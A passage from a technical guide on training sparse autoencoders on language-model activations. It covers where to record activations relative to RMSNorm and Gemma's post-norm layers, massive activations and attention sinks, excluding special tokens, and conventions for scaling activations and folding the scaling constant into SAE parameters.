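| After the division, r | 32 | 0.05 | 600 |
| After the gain, n | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The Bird-MAE fix worked because its code records the output of the complete normalisation layer, including the gain. If someone had folded the gain into the MLP weights before recording, the model would have worked exactly as before, with a nearly zero column in W_eff for dimension 296, but the SAE would have received r with the outlier intact. Recording at TransformerLens's hook_normalized would also leave the outlier in the SAE's input, even with unfolded weights, because that hook comes before the gain.

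Other models may not have such a small gain. In a language model of 51 million parameters, McClendon and colleagues found a gain of 0.69 on the largest coordinate, against a median of about 1.25 for ordinary coordinates. Those gains would reduce a ratio of 600 only to about 330. The gain can also make the imbalance worse. In the layer of Qwen3-4B where extreme values first appear, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the first token's normalised vector was concentrated in coordinates with large gains, and that its norm after the gain was much larger than that of other tokens.

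The difference may come from the coordinate's function. Bird-MAE's outlier is huge on every content token, so it does little to distinguish them, and suppressing it does the model little harm. In language models, extreme values usually occur on only a few tokens, and later attention blocks use those values.

### Massive activations in language models

Researchers call these values massive activations. A common definition, which McClendon and colleagues cite, requires a coordinate to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median size. Smaller models show the same pattern at lower values.

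Sun and colleagues traced how massive activations form in the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early blocks, usually MLP blocks, write very large values into a few coordinates of the residual stream. These values persist because later blocks add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. One or more blocks near the end then cancel them by writing roughly the opposite values. In Qwen3-8B, the large values appear in the seventh of 36 layers and disappear in the last two. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes them to a single MLP block, after which the residual stream only carries them forward.

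The MLP blocks in these models multiply two linear functions of their input together, after passing one of them through a smooth gating function. On the affected tokens, the gating function hardly changes its input, so the block's output is approximately quadratic. For a few output coordinates, one input direction s dominates:

u_k ≈ λ_k (s · r)²

Here u_k is the k-th output coordinate, and λ_k is a constant that is very large for those few coordinates. Doubling the input's component along s quadruples the output. Because the affected coordinates share almost the same s, they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

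The first token almost always triggers this. It can attend only to itself, so each early attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and together these maps push it towards s. When Sun and colleagues put every vocabulary item in first position, between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of them produced massive activations, depending on the model. The same items rarely did so in other positions. Full stops and newlines can also trigger the effect, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves wherever they appear.

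Such values do little harm because every block receives its input through a normalisation layer. However large the raw vector is, no coordinate of r can exceed √d. The few massive coordinates account for almost all of the norm and the others shrink towards zero, so different first tokens have nearly the same r.

Attention heads can use this fixed vector to reduce their output to almost nothing. A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant, and many heads put the surplus on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found that, for the median head in a GPT-2 Medium model, the vector contributed by the start token was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends mostly to the start token outputs very little.

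Massive activations may also help during training. Gradients from many later positions accumulate at an attention sink, and *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that a large activation norm there limits them, since normalisation shrinks the gradient in proportion to the norm. In the paper's experiments, reducing the gradient another way made massive activations much smaller, but attention sinks remained.

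However, models can predict well without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter pre-norm model whose largest activation was 3,818. In an otherwise similar model with an extra normalisation on each block's output, as in Gemma, the largest activation was only 520, and perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was slightly lower, at 9.8 instead of 10.1.

The affected coordinates can't be looked up in advance for a new model. McClendon and colleagues found that three versions of Pythia-410m, trained from different random seeds, shared none of their top three coordinates. In one of them, the top three coordinates made up 55 percent of the sink token's squared norm at training step 16,000 and 99 percent at the end of training.

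### Excluding start, end and padding tokens

Lieberum and colleagues excluded start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens when training and evaluating Gemma Scope. They don't give a reason, but the mechanics above suggest several.

Padding tokens only fill sequences up to equal length and carry no content. A start token at the beginning of every sequence can attend only to itself, so its activation at any given layer is the same vector in every text. An end token can attend to the text before it, but it marks a boundary and has no meaning of its own.

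A single start token can dominate the training loss. Suppose a sequence has 1,024 tokens and the first has 50 times the norm of the others. Its squared norm is 2,500 times theirs, so it accounts for about 71 percent of the sequence's total squared norm. An SAE that reproduced the start token perfectly and output zero everywhere else would have an FVU of only about 0.29, despite having learned nothing about language. The problem is much smaller on normalised inputs, because normalisation gives the first token the same norm as the rest, though the learned gain can still increase it.

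*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured, for three models, the share of activation variance along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. The figures below come from sequences of up to 128 tokens. The Llama and Gemma runs omitted the start token that the software normally adds.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
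| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.24% | 91.25% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.79% | 8.69% |

In GPT-2, removing one position per sequence solves almost the whole problem. In Llama-3.1-8B it hardly helps, and also removing the tokenizer's special tokens makes no further difference. Delimiters with massive activations are a plausible cause of the remaining problem. Gemma-2-2B has no dominant direction with or without these removals, which fits the finding that normalising block outputs limits extreme values. But the test omitted Gemma's usual start token, so it can't measure how much Gemma Scope gained by excluding that token.

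Filtering by token type can also miss the first position. Qwen3-4B has no start token, yet Shi and colleagues found massive activations on its first token across varied inputs. A filter that removes start, end and padding tokens would keep that token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* excluded newlines as well as start and padding tokens from its neuron statistics.

An SAE trained without the start token may reconstruct that token's vector badly. Replacing the real activation with a bad reconstruction would disturb every attention head that uses the token as a sink. Leaving the real activations in place at all positions excluded from training avoids this.

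### A recording checklist

1. **Choose the vector.** Write down whether the SAE will train on x, r or n, and for which block.
2. **Fix the weights.** Record the library version and whether it folded gains or centred weights. To record n, keep the original gains.
3. **Test the hook on one token.** Compute r and n by hand from x and compare them with the recorded vector. For Gemma, use 1 + w as the gain.
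4. **Inspect every coordinate.** Plot the mean and maximum absolute value of each, ideally beside a model that is known to train well.
5. **Locate any outlier.** If it is large on nearly all tokens, check its gain at the pre-norm layer. If the gain is close to zero, record n. If not, n will contain the outlier too.
6. **Filter the tokens.** Remove start, end and padding tokens, and the first position even when the model has no start token. Then list the tokens with the largest remaining norms, since delimiters may be among them.
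7. **Save what the recording loses.** Keep the root mean square of x for each token and one copy of the gains, plus the mean and the bias for LayerNorm.
8. **Reuse the filter.** Apply it to the evaluation data, and keep the real activations at excluded positions when measuring delta loss.

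## Recording block outputs in Gemma models, which normalise twice

In a model with only pre-norm layers, a block's output u is added directly to the residual stream, so there is one obvious place to record it. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 apply a post-norm layer to u before adding it, so a researcher has to choose whether to record before or after that layer. In Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, the attention SAEs use activations recorded before the post-norm layer, and the MLP SAEs use activations recorded after it.

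### One Gemma layer, with the recording points

A Gemma layer has four RMSNorm layers, two for each block. The names below are the ones the software project Forgather lists for Gemma 3.

1. `input_layernorm` rescales a copy of the stream, and the attention heads compute their outputs from it. Joined end to end, these outputs form z. **The attention SAEs record z.**
2. The output matrix turns z into u = W_O z.
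3. `post_attention_layernorm` rescales u, and the model adds the result to the stream.
4. `pre_feedforward_layernorm` rescales a copy of the new stream, and the MLP block computes its own u from it.
5. `post_feedforward_layernorm` rescales that u into v = Norm_post(u). **The MLP SAEs record v.**
6. The model adds v to the stream. **The residual-stream SAEs record the sum.**

Google DeepMind explains that Gemma 3 also normalises the queries and keys inside attention, replacing the cap that Gemma 2 put on attention scores. This changes how much weight each head gives to each token, but it adds no normalisation layer to z.

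Lieberum and colleagues train sparse autoencoders at all three points in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but only on the residual stream at three layers of the 27B model. McDougall and colleagues cover all three points in every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

The names in the released files can mislead. In Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the SAEs in the `attn_out` folder take z as input, before the output matrix is applied. In Gemma 2 2B, confusing z with u causes an immediate error, because z has 2,048 coordinates and u has 2,304. The MLP's u and v both have 2,304 coordinates, so confusing them produces bad SAE results without an error. The same layer name can also mean different things in different models. In the common Llama code, `post_attention_layernorm` is the MLP block's pre-norm layer.

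### How a latent's contribution reaches the stream

An SAE trained on v writes it as a sum of decoder directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its latent's value fᵢ, plus a bias and a reconstruction error e. The model then adds v to the stream:

x_new = x + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec + e

A latent with a value of 3 adds three times its decoder direction to the stream, regardless of the other latents' values. A researcher can remove its contribution by subtracting that vector, without adjusting anything else.

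Suppose the SAE had been trained on u instead. The post-norm layer would then act on the whole sum:

x_new = x + g ⊙ (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec + e) / RMS(u)

After the post-norm, whose gain is g, each latent contributes fᵢ(g ⊙ dᵢ) / RMS(u). RMS(u) depends on the block's entire output at that token.

For example, suppose a dictionary has two latents with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the gains are one. At one token the latents have values 3 and 4, so u = (3, 4). Its root mean square is about 3.54, so the stream receives (0.85, 1.13). At another token the first latent is still 3 but the second is inactive, so u = (3, 0) and the stream receives (1.41, 0). The first latent contributes 0.85 at the first token and 1.41 at the second, although its value is the same at both.

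Removing a latent is ambiguous for the same reason. If a researcher removes the second latent at the first token and keeps the old divisor, the stream receives (0.85, 0), which is the first latent's contribution to the original write. If the post-norm layer recomputes its divisor, the stream receives (1.41, 0), which is what the edited model would write.

### Two tokens whose outputs differ only in norm

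Whether the SAE is placed before or after the normalisation also changes what it learns. Suppose the MLP block outputs u = (1, 5, 7) at one token and u = (10, 50, 70) at another. The two vectors have the same direction, but their norms are about 8.7 and 87.

Before the post-norm layer, a 10 percent reconstruction error gives a squared error of 0.75 at the first token and 75 at the second. An SAE that reconstructed the second token's vector perfectly and output zero for the first would miss only 1 percent of the total squared norm. After the post-norm layer, with gains of one, both vectors are (0.2, 1, 1.4). A 10 percent error then gives a squared error of 0.03 at each token, and outputting zero for either one would miss half of the total squared norm.

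The model adds the same vector to the stream in both cases, so the hundredfold weighting does not reflect how much each token's output matters later. The weighting can also seriously harm the reconstruction of the short vector. For example, an SAE error of norm 3 at right angles to u turns the long vector by about 2 degrees and the short one by about 19. The post-norm layer then rescales both reconstructions to full size, so the stream receives a vector that is 19 degrees off at the first token.

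Some reconstruction errors matter less when the SAE is placed before the post-norm layer. If the SAE shrinks every reconstruction to 80 percent of the right length, the layer cancels the error completely when it divides by the vector's root mean square. If the SAE is placed after the layer, the same shrinkage makes the block's output to the residual stream 20 percent too small.

An SAE trained on v loses information about how strongly the MLP block responded. The block's second matrix computes u as a weighted sum of neuron values, so if every neuron becomes ten times as active, u grows tenfold but v stays the same. u is also more convenient for explaining latents in terms of neurons, since each neuron adds a fixed direction to it. The division by RMS(u) is the only nonlinear step between the neurons and the stream, so a dictionary can have a simple additive relation to the neurons if it is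 trained before that step, or to the stream if it is trained after, but not to both.

Lieberum and colleagues don't give a reason for choosing v for the MLP SAEs. The choice suits work on the residual stream, where latents from many blocks have to be added in the same coordinates.

### The shape of the post-norm outputs

With gains of one, every v would lie on a sphere of radius √d. The learned gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, as Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, state formally. For RMSNorm, every output satisfies

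(v₁/g₁)² + (v₂/g₂)² + … + (v_d/g_d)² = d

The norm of v therefore lies between √d times the smallest absolute gain and √d times the largest. With the earlier gains of (1, 2, 0.5), it can range from 0.87 to 3.46, depending on the direction of u.

This makes it hard for a Gemma block to write nothing to the residual stream. In a model with only pre-norm layers, a block can leave a token's residual stream nearly unchanged by producing a u close to zero. In Gemma, the post-norm layer scales a small u up to full size, unless u is so small that the constant ε dominates the denominator. A Gemma block can also write little by producing a u that lies mostly along coordinates with small gains.

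The same applies to attention sinks. A head that puts most of its attention on the first token can still output very little compared with the other heads in its block. But if all the heads did this, the post-norm layer would enlarge their small combined output. A dictionary on v should therefore contain some latents for what a block writes when its output before the post-norm is small, and those latents could be active on many tokens. This is a prediction from the formula, which could be checked by looking at the most frequently active latents in the MLP SAEs.

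### Why the post-norm gain can't be folded into the output matrix

A post-norm gain can't be folded into the next step, because that step is an addition and has no weights. Changing the coordinates of the residual stream can't absorb the gains of all the blocks either, because the blocks share those coordinates but each has its own post-norm gain.

The remaining idea is to fold backwards, into the matrix that produced u. For an attention block, the correct output is

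v = g ⊙ u / RMS(u), with u = W_O z

Replace W_O with diag(g) W_O and set the post-norm gain to one. The matrix now produces g ⊙ u, and the layer divides this by its own root mean square:

v_folded = g ⊙ u / RMS(g ⊙ u)

The numerator is right, but the divisor has changed from RMS(u) to RMS(g ⊙ u). With gains of (1, 2, 0.5), this gives:

| u | Correct output | Output after folding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
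| (1, 5, 7) | (0.20, 2.00, 0.70) | (0.16, 1.63, 0.57) | 0.81 |
| (7, 5, 1) | (1.40, 2.00, 0.10) | (0.99, 1.42, 0.07) | 0.71 |

The folded outputs point the right way but are too short, by a different factor for each vector, so no single constant can correct them. No other choice of matrix would help, because RMSNorm without a gain always returns a vector of norm √3 (about 1.73) in this example, while the correct outputs have norms of 2.13 and 2.44. Folding fails even when the gain is uniform. If every gain is 2, folding doubles u, but RMSNorm's division cancels the doubling, so the model loses the factor of 2.

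The code that Lieberum and colleagues provide for loading Gemma 2 2B folds the gains of the pre-attention, pre-MLP and final normalisation layers, but they warn in a comment that the two post-norm layers have to keep theirs.

### From an attention latent to the stream

An attention SAE in Gemma Scope is one step further back than u, so its decoder directions are not even in the stream's coordinates. A latent with value fᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ goes through three operations before the addition:

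1. The output matrix turns dᵢ into W_O dᵢ, which may be much longer or shorter than dᵢ.
2. The post-norm layer divides by RMS(W_O z), which depends on the full output of all the heads.
3. The gain multiplies each coordinate.

The stream therefore receives

fᵢ · (g ⊙ W_O dᵢ) / RMS(W_O z)

For a given fᵢ, only the divisor, RMS(W_O z), changes from token to token. The direction g ⊙ W_O dᵢ is fixed, so a researcher can compute it once for each latent and compare it with MLP decoder directions or later encoder directions. To calculate how much of this direction the latent adds, the researcher also needs to save the divisor for every token. If fᵢ is 10, the latent adds twice this direction when the divisor is 5 and half of it when the divisor is 20.

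Tracing the contribution back to individual source tokens adds another divisor. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* writes Gemma 2's attention output as a sum over source tokens. Token j's contribution to the stream at token i is divided by RMS(xⱼ), from the pre-norm layer at the source, and by the RMS of the complete attention output at i. The first divisor depends only on the source token, but the second depends on every token the heads attended to, so changing one source token also slightly rescales all the others' contributions.

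Recording z may be worth the extra steps. In Gemma 2 2B, each decoder direction splits into eight pieces of 256 numbers, one per head, and the norms of the pieces show which heads a latent draws on. The output matrix mixes the heads, so this can't be read directly from u or v. Anyone who has saved z can also compute u and v later from the model's weights.

But z can contain information that never leaves the block. Gemma 2 9B has 16 heads of size 256, so z has 4,096 coordinates, while the stream has 3,584. The output matrix must therefore map at least 512 independent directions of z to zero. Training an SAE on z still penalises errors along those directions, even though they can't affect anything later in the model. In Gemma 2 2B and 27B, z has fewer coordinates than the stream, so the dimensions don't force the output matrix to discard any directions.

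### Why designers add post-norm layers

The only reason Google DeepMind gives for normalising twice is training stability. Kim and colleagues tested this by training models of three sizes, with and without post-norm layers, on 30 billion tokens each, using five seeds for every size and design. The table gives the models' average scores on five benchmarks, excluding runs in which training diverged.

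| Parameters | Score, pre-norm only | Score, with post-norm layers | Diverged, pre-norm only | Diverged, with post-norm layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 49.69 | 51.57 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 1.5 billion | 53.71 | 56.55 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 3.2 billion | 56.69 | 58.56 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The comparison used the learning rate that worked best for the pre-norm models, so it wasn't biased against them. However, the models were fairly small, and the pre-norm score at the largest size comes from only two runs.

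Their explanation concerns gradients. In a simplified MLP block, the gradient for the second matrix is proportional to the values of the neurons. Very large neuron values therefore cause very large updates, which can make the values larger still. With a post-norm layer, the gradient has an upper limit proportional to

‖h‖ / ‖u‖

where h is the vector of neuron values. If all the neurons become ten times as active, u grows tenfold too, and the limit stays where it was.

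Most of the benefit of the post-norm seems to come from its division. When Kim and colleagues fixed the post-norm gain at one, training still had fewer gradient spikes and a lower loss than with pre-norm layers alone. Training the gain lowered the loss only slightly further.

Post-norm layers also limit how fast the residual stream can grow. With gains of one, each block in Gemma 2 2B would add a vector of norm 48. The sum of all 52 vectors would have a norm of about 346 if they were orthogonal, and at most 2,496, if they all pointed the same way. Kan and colleagues prove more generally that the average size of the stream's coordinates grows at most linearly with depth, at a rate that depends on the largest gain. For models with only pre-norm layers, their upper limit is exponential, even with weight decay. This doesn't show that any particular pre-norm model will grow that fast, but Kim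 and colleagues did observe exponential growth in theirs.

The limit depends on the gains, which training can increase. Unsloth, which makes software for fine-tuning language models, found that activations in Gemma 3 models from 1B to 27B exceed 65,504, the largest number that the float16 format can hold. Values that large must come from large gains, large starting vectors, or large values inside a block that its post-norm layer then shrinks, because a few dozen post-norm outputs with gains near one can't produce them. So post-norm layers don't guarantee that a Gemma activation is small, and the typical norm of v can still differ between layers. This is one reason Gemma Scope divides the activations from each recording point by a constant before training.

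The post-norm layers also do not give all tokens the same norm in the residual stream. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, found that the first token's norm peaks at about 310 times the usual value in Llama 3.1 8B and about 11 times in Gemma 3 12B. These models differ in many other ways, so the post-norm layers may not account for the whole difference. A factor of 11 is still large for an SAE on the residual stream, because squared error would count that token about 120 times as heavily as an ordinary one. Lieberum and colleagues met a similar problem in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, where the tokens that introduce the user's message have much larger norms than the rest. They left those tokens out of training.

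### Block outputs in other open models

OLMo 2, another open model family, from the Allen Institute for AI, also normalises block outputs. According to Kim and colleagues, its attention blocks normalise the queries and keys instead of the input to the block. The values, which the heads average, are computed directly from the raw stream, so a source token with a longer stream vector has longer values and counts for more in the average. OLMo 2's attention blocks therefore have no normalised input to record. This arrangement also weakens the argument that an SAE can ignore the norm of x because the next block never receives it. In Kim and colleagues' training runs, it performed about as well as Gemma's arrangement, though slightly worse in the smaller models.

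A researcher copying Gemma Scope's recording points to another model could therefore copy their position in the code, for example by recording whatever comes out of the MLP module, or copy the property that makes the MLP dictionaries convenient, which is that they describe exactly what the block adds to the stream. Researchers usually want to keep this property, and the right position for doing so depends on the model.

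| Layout | Examples | What an MLP block adds to the stream | Steps from z to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm layers only | Llama, Qwen | u | Output matrix |
| Pre-norm and post-norm layers | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 | v | Output matrix, division, gain |
| Normalised outputs, with normalised queries and keys | OLMo 2 | v | Output matrix, division, gain |

For attention, it is safe to copy the recording position from a Llama model, but the resulting latents must be interpreted differently. In Llama, a latent on z reaches the stream only through the output matrix, so its contribution is fᵢ W_O dᵢ and doesn't depend on the other latents. In Gemma or OLMo 2, calculating that contribution also requires the normalisation layer's divisor.

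A quick way to check the MLP recording point in any of these models is to subtract the residual stream just before the MLP block's addition from the stream just after it. If the difference matches the recorded MLP output, apart from rounding, the decoder directions will add directly to the stream. If each coordinate differs by its own factor, and the ratios between those factors stay the same from token to token, the output was recorded before the post-norm layer.

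## Scaling activations by one constant per layer

Before training, Gemma Scope divides all the activations from a given recording point by a single number, a step called dataset scaling. This preserves the vectors' directions and relative lengths. It changes only the units, but most of an SAE's training settings depend on those units.

### How much norms differ between layers

Naihin and Stambler give typical norms for Qwen3-8B of about 58 at layer 9, 98 at layer 18 and 407 at layer 27. The norm grows 1.7-fold from layer 9 to layer 18 and 4.2-fold from layer 18 to layer 27. Mistral-7B has vectors of the same width, 4,096, but its norm at layer 8 is only 6.3.

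Norms also grow with depth in other models, such as GPT-2 small (4.3-fold) and Gemma 2 2B (1.5-fold). Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found this growth earlier, and Lawson and colleagues confirmed it over 10 million tokens. The range widens when attention and MLP outputs are included. Lieberum and colleagues report that norms can vary by multiple orders of magnitude between layers and recording points.

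### Why the penalty has to follow the norm

Suppose every activation at some layer becomes s times as long. An SAE can adapt by multiplying its latent values, biases and thresholds by s, and it will then activate the same latents on every token as before. Its squared error grows by a factor of s², and the sum of its latent values by a factor of s. The number of active latents doesn't change. To keep the same balance between error and sparsity, the penalty coefficient λ has to change as follows:

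L0 penalty: λ_new = s² λ

L1 penalty: λ_new = s λ

Between layers 9 and 27 of Qwen3-8B, s is 407/58, or about 7, so the same percentage error produces about 49 times as much squared error at layer 27. An L0 penalty has to be about 49 times as large there, and an L1 penalty about 7 times as large. This assumes that norms vary between tokens by about the same proportion at both layers. With the 4.3-fold growth in GPT-2 small, an L0 penalty has to be about 18 times as large, and with the 1.5-fold growth in Gemma 2 2B, it has to be a little more than twice as large.

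Using the same L0 penalty λ at every layer causes a problem when activation sizes differ. If a latent's direction is at right angles to the rest of the reconstruction and it contributes a component of length a, activating it reduces the squared error by a² and adds λ to the penalty. This lowers the total loss only if a is greater than √λ. With λ = 4, the cutoff is 2 at every layer, which is 3.4 percent of the length of a typical vector at layer 9 but only 0.5 percent at layer 27. The SAE at layer 27 will therefore use latents for much finer detail, and its L0 will usually be higher.

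An L1 penalty also distorts the latent values. For the same isolated latent, training minimises

(a − f)² + λf

which gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 4, every active latent comes out 2 too small. A latent that should be 29 at layer 9 loses 7 percent of its value, while one that should be 204 at layer 27 loses 1 percent.

As expected, SAEs trained on all layers of GPT-2 with one L1 coefficient per run tended to have a higher L0 in layers with longer vectors, although a straight line fitted the relationship poorly. L0 could be around 100 in some layers and around 10 in others. Two comparison runs multiplied the coefficient by the square of each layer's mean norm, and the positive relationship between norm and L0 disappeared. Instead, L0 rose and then fell with depth.

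The comparison runs also capped every latent value below one, added noise before the cap and let decoder directions have any length, so the improvement can't be credited to scaling alone. The cap made the L1 penalty behave much like a count, which is why the square of the norm was the right factor. The new design didn't reconstruct better than the original. The two had about the same effect on GPT-2's prediction loss, including at a layer where their L0 was almost identical.

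### Thresholds, learning rates and starting values

The bandwidth is another setting in JumpReLU SAEs that depends on the scale of the activations. It is the width of a narrow window around each latent's threshold, and training estimates the threshold's gradient from the tokens whose values fall inside that window. Lieberum and colleagues found that a bandwidth of 0.001 worked well on activations with a mean squared norm of 1. When the bandwidth was too small, the thresholds failed to train and the SAEs were not sparse.

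A rough calculation shows how easily that could happen on raw activations. Suppose an encoder direction points at random in 4,096 dimensions and its values follow a bell curve centred on zero. If the activations have norm 1, about 2.6 percent of the values fall inside a window of width 0.001 near zero. With Gemma Scope's batch size of 4,096, about 100 tokens per batch help train the threshold. If the activations have norm 407, the share falls to 0.006 percent, or about one token every four batches.

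TopK SAEs avoid the penalty problem because they have no sparsity penalty and use no threshold during training. Scaling still helps them because of the learning rate. Most SAE projects train with the Adam optimiser, whose steps are about the same size whether gradients are large or small, so a bias that has to reach a value seven times as large at layer 27 needs about seven times as many steps at the same learning rate.

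SAE training can be more sensitive to starting values than to any other setting. The cosine-scored SAEs of Naihin and Stambler multiply every latent's score by a learned scale, which starts at √d, or 64 in a model of width 4,096. At layer 8 of Mistral-7B, where the norm is 6.3, this starting value was ten times too large, and every latent died. At layer 16, 97.6 percent died. At layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, 64 was about six times too small, but training could recover because the latents stayed active and kept receiving gradients. Starting from the measured mean norm fixed the problem in Mistral-7B but made a 50-million-token run at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B slightly worse. Naihin and Stambler therefore recommend it only when √d and the measured norm differ by more than a factor of two, and mainly when √d is larger.

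A similar problem affects matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time until the remaining error is shorter than a fixed length. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens library, warns that this length doesn't adjust to the input norm. Its example uses 0.1, but it says some layers may need 10 or even 50. A value of 10 would be 17 percent of a typical vector's length at layer 9 of Qwen3-8B and 2.5 percent at layer 27. At layer 8 of Mistral-7B it would exceed the length of the whole vector, so the SAE could stop almost at once.

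### The scaling conventions

Gemma Scope divides by the root mean square of the norms:

C = √(average of ‖x‖²)

x_scaled = x / C

The scaled activations then have a mean squared norm of 1, so the L0 penalty directly determines the minimum contribution that makes a latent worth activating. For some SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues used an L0 penalty of 0.0006, which gave an L0 of about 50. The square root of 0.0006 is about 0.024, so by the earlier argument a latent has to contribute at least about 2.4 percent of the typical norm.

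The AI company Anthropic published a different convention in April 2024. As Lieberum and colleagues describe it, the scaled activations have a mean norm of √d:

C = (average of ‖x‖) / √d

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula for a collection of 256 SAEs and transcoders on Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate constant for each recording point. The formula uses the average norm, so individual tokens still have different norms, although the paper's description of normalising the input "to have a 2-norm of √D" could be read as giving every token that norm.

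In SAELens, the setting for this scaling is `normalize_activations`. To match Anthropic's setup, Decode Research recommends `expected_average_only_in` and Anthropic's version of the JumpReLU sparsity penalty. The example for that version starts thresholds at 0.1 with a bandwidth of 2. The example for Google DeepMind's version uses 0.01 for both, also with `expected_average_only_in`.

**Converting settings.** In the smallest Gemma 2 model, √d is 48. If all tokens have similar norms, switching from Gemma Scope's convention to Anthropic's makes every vector 48 times as long. L1 penalties, thresholds and bandwidths must then be multiplied by 48, and L0 penalties by 48², or 2,304. A bandwidth of 0.001 becomes 0.048, and an L0 penalty of 0.0006 becomes 1.38. Switching from Anthropic's convention to Gemma Scope's reduces the starting threshold in the SAELens example from 0.01 to about 0.0002, a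 fifth of Gemma Scope's value.

The exact factor depends on how much norms vary, because the root mean square is never smaller than the mean. If half the tokens have norm 40 and half have norm 80, the mean is 60 and the root mean square is 63.2. The L0 factor is then

2,304 × (63.2 / 60)² ≈ 2,560

A few extreme tokens can make the difference much larger. Suppose 999 tokens have norm 50 and one has norm 2,500. The mean is 52, but the root mean square is 94. Under Gemma Scope's convention, the one long token would shrink the others to a norm of about 0.53, and a fixed L0 penalty would be about 3.5 times as strong for them as intended. Under Anthropic's convention, the penalty would be only about 10 percent too strong. Either way, the constant should come from the same filtered tokens as the training data, without start tokens and other extreme positions.

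The definition of the loss also affects whether a sparsity penalty needs rescaling. Poduval and colleagues scale their vectors to a mean squared norm of d but also divide the squared error by d. These factors cancel, so the error is in the same units as Gemma Scope's. An L0 penalty would carry over unchanged, but a threshold would still need the factor of √d.

**Standardising each coordinate.** A third approach subtracts each coordinate's mean over the dataset, μᵢ, and divides by its standard deviation, σᵢ:

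x_scaled,ᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Standardising each coordinate gives a mean squared norm of d, but it also weights the squared error in the original coordinates by 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the coordinate's standard deviation. A coordinate that hardly varies therefore counts as much as one that varies a lot. This could reduce an outlier like the one in Bird-MAE, which would stay 600 times as large as its neighbours under a single constant. It also makes the SAE use latents on coordinates that may contain little except noise. A penalty from the other conventions can't be converted by a single factor, because the relative importance of different errors has changed.

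| Convention | Scaled activation | Typical norm for d = 2,304 | L0 penalty matching 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared norm of 1 | x / √(average of ‖x‖²) | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Mean norm of √d | √d · x / (average of ‖x‖) | 48 | About 1.4 |
| Mean squared norm of d, error divided by d | √d · x / √(average of ‖x‖²) | 48 | 0.0006 |
| Each coordinate standardised | (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ | 48 | No exact match |

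### Folding the constant back into the SAE

An SAE trained on scaled activations would normally need the constant every time someone used it. Lieberum and colleagues remove this requirement by folding C into the SAE's parameters after training. During training, their SAE subtracts the decoder bias before encoding, so the full computation on a raw activation x is

f = JumpReLU_θ(W_enc(x/C − b_dec) + b_enc)

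x̂ = C(W_dec f + b_dec)

The derivation uses one property of JumpReLU. If C is positive, a value z exceeds the threshold θ exactly when Cz exceeds Cθ. Multiplying the output by C therefore gives the same result as multiplying both the input and the threshold by C:

C · JumpReLU_θ(z) = JumpReLU_Cθ(Cz)

Now define new latent values f′ = Cf. Multiplying everything inside the encoder by C cancels the division of x:

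f′ = JumpReLU_Cθ(W_enc x − C W_enc b_dec + C b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f′ + C b_dec

This is an ordinary SAE on raw activations. Its two weight matrices are the same as before, and the other parameters are

b_enc′ = C b_enc − C W_enc b_dec

b_dec′ = C b_dec

θ′ = Cθ

For example, take C = 10, an encoder direction of (0.6, 0.8), an encoder bias of −0.1, a threshold of 0.3 and no decoder bias. Dividing the raw vector (3, 4) by C gives (0.3, 0.4), so the latent's value is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is above the threshold. The decoder output is 0.4 times the latent's decoder direction, and multiplying by C makes it 4 times that direction. Folding C into the parameters changes the encoder bias to −1 and the threshold to 3. The latent's value on the raw vector is then 5 − 1 = 4, which is above the new threshold, and the reconstruction is again 4 times the decoder direction.

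The reconstruction is identical, but the latent's value is now ten times as large. This is easy to miss in the published derivation, which uses f for the latents both before and after folding. With Gemma Scope's convention, C would be roughly 58 at layer 9 of Qwen3-8B and 407 at layer 27. A scaled latent value of 0.5 would become 29 at layer 9 and about 204 at layer 27, although in both cases the latent contributes half the length of a typical vector.

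Anyone who steers a model by setting latents by hand has to allow for the difference in typical norm between layers. Setting a latent to 100 would add a vector almost twice as long as the typical residual stream vector at layer 9, but only a quarter as long as the typical one at layer 27. Dividing a released latent's value by the layer's typical norm makes it comparable across layers.

Folding C into the weights doesn't have to change the latents. Dividing the encoder weights by C and multiplying the decoder weights by C would keep the value at 0.5 but give every decoder direction a norm of C. Gemma Scope keeps decoder directions at norm one, so the latents have to be multiplied by C instead. The norm of the decoder directions therefore shows which version a released SAE uses.

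*Llama Scope* also rescales each latent after folding in the scaling constant. During training, its decoder directions can have any norm, and TopK ranks each latent by its value times that norm. For release, He and colleagues rescale each decoder direction to norm one and multiply the latent's encoder weights and bias by the old norm. Each latent therefore has its own conversion factor between its training and released values.

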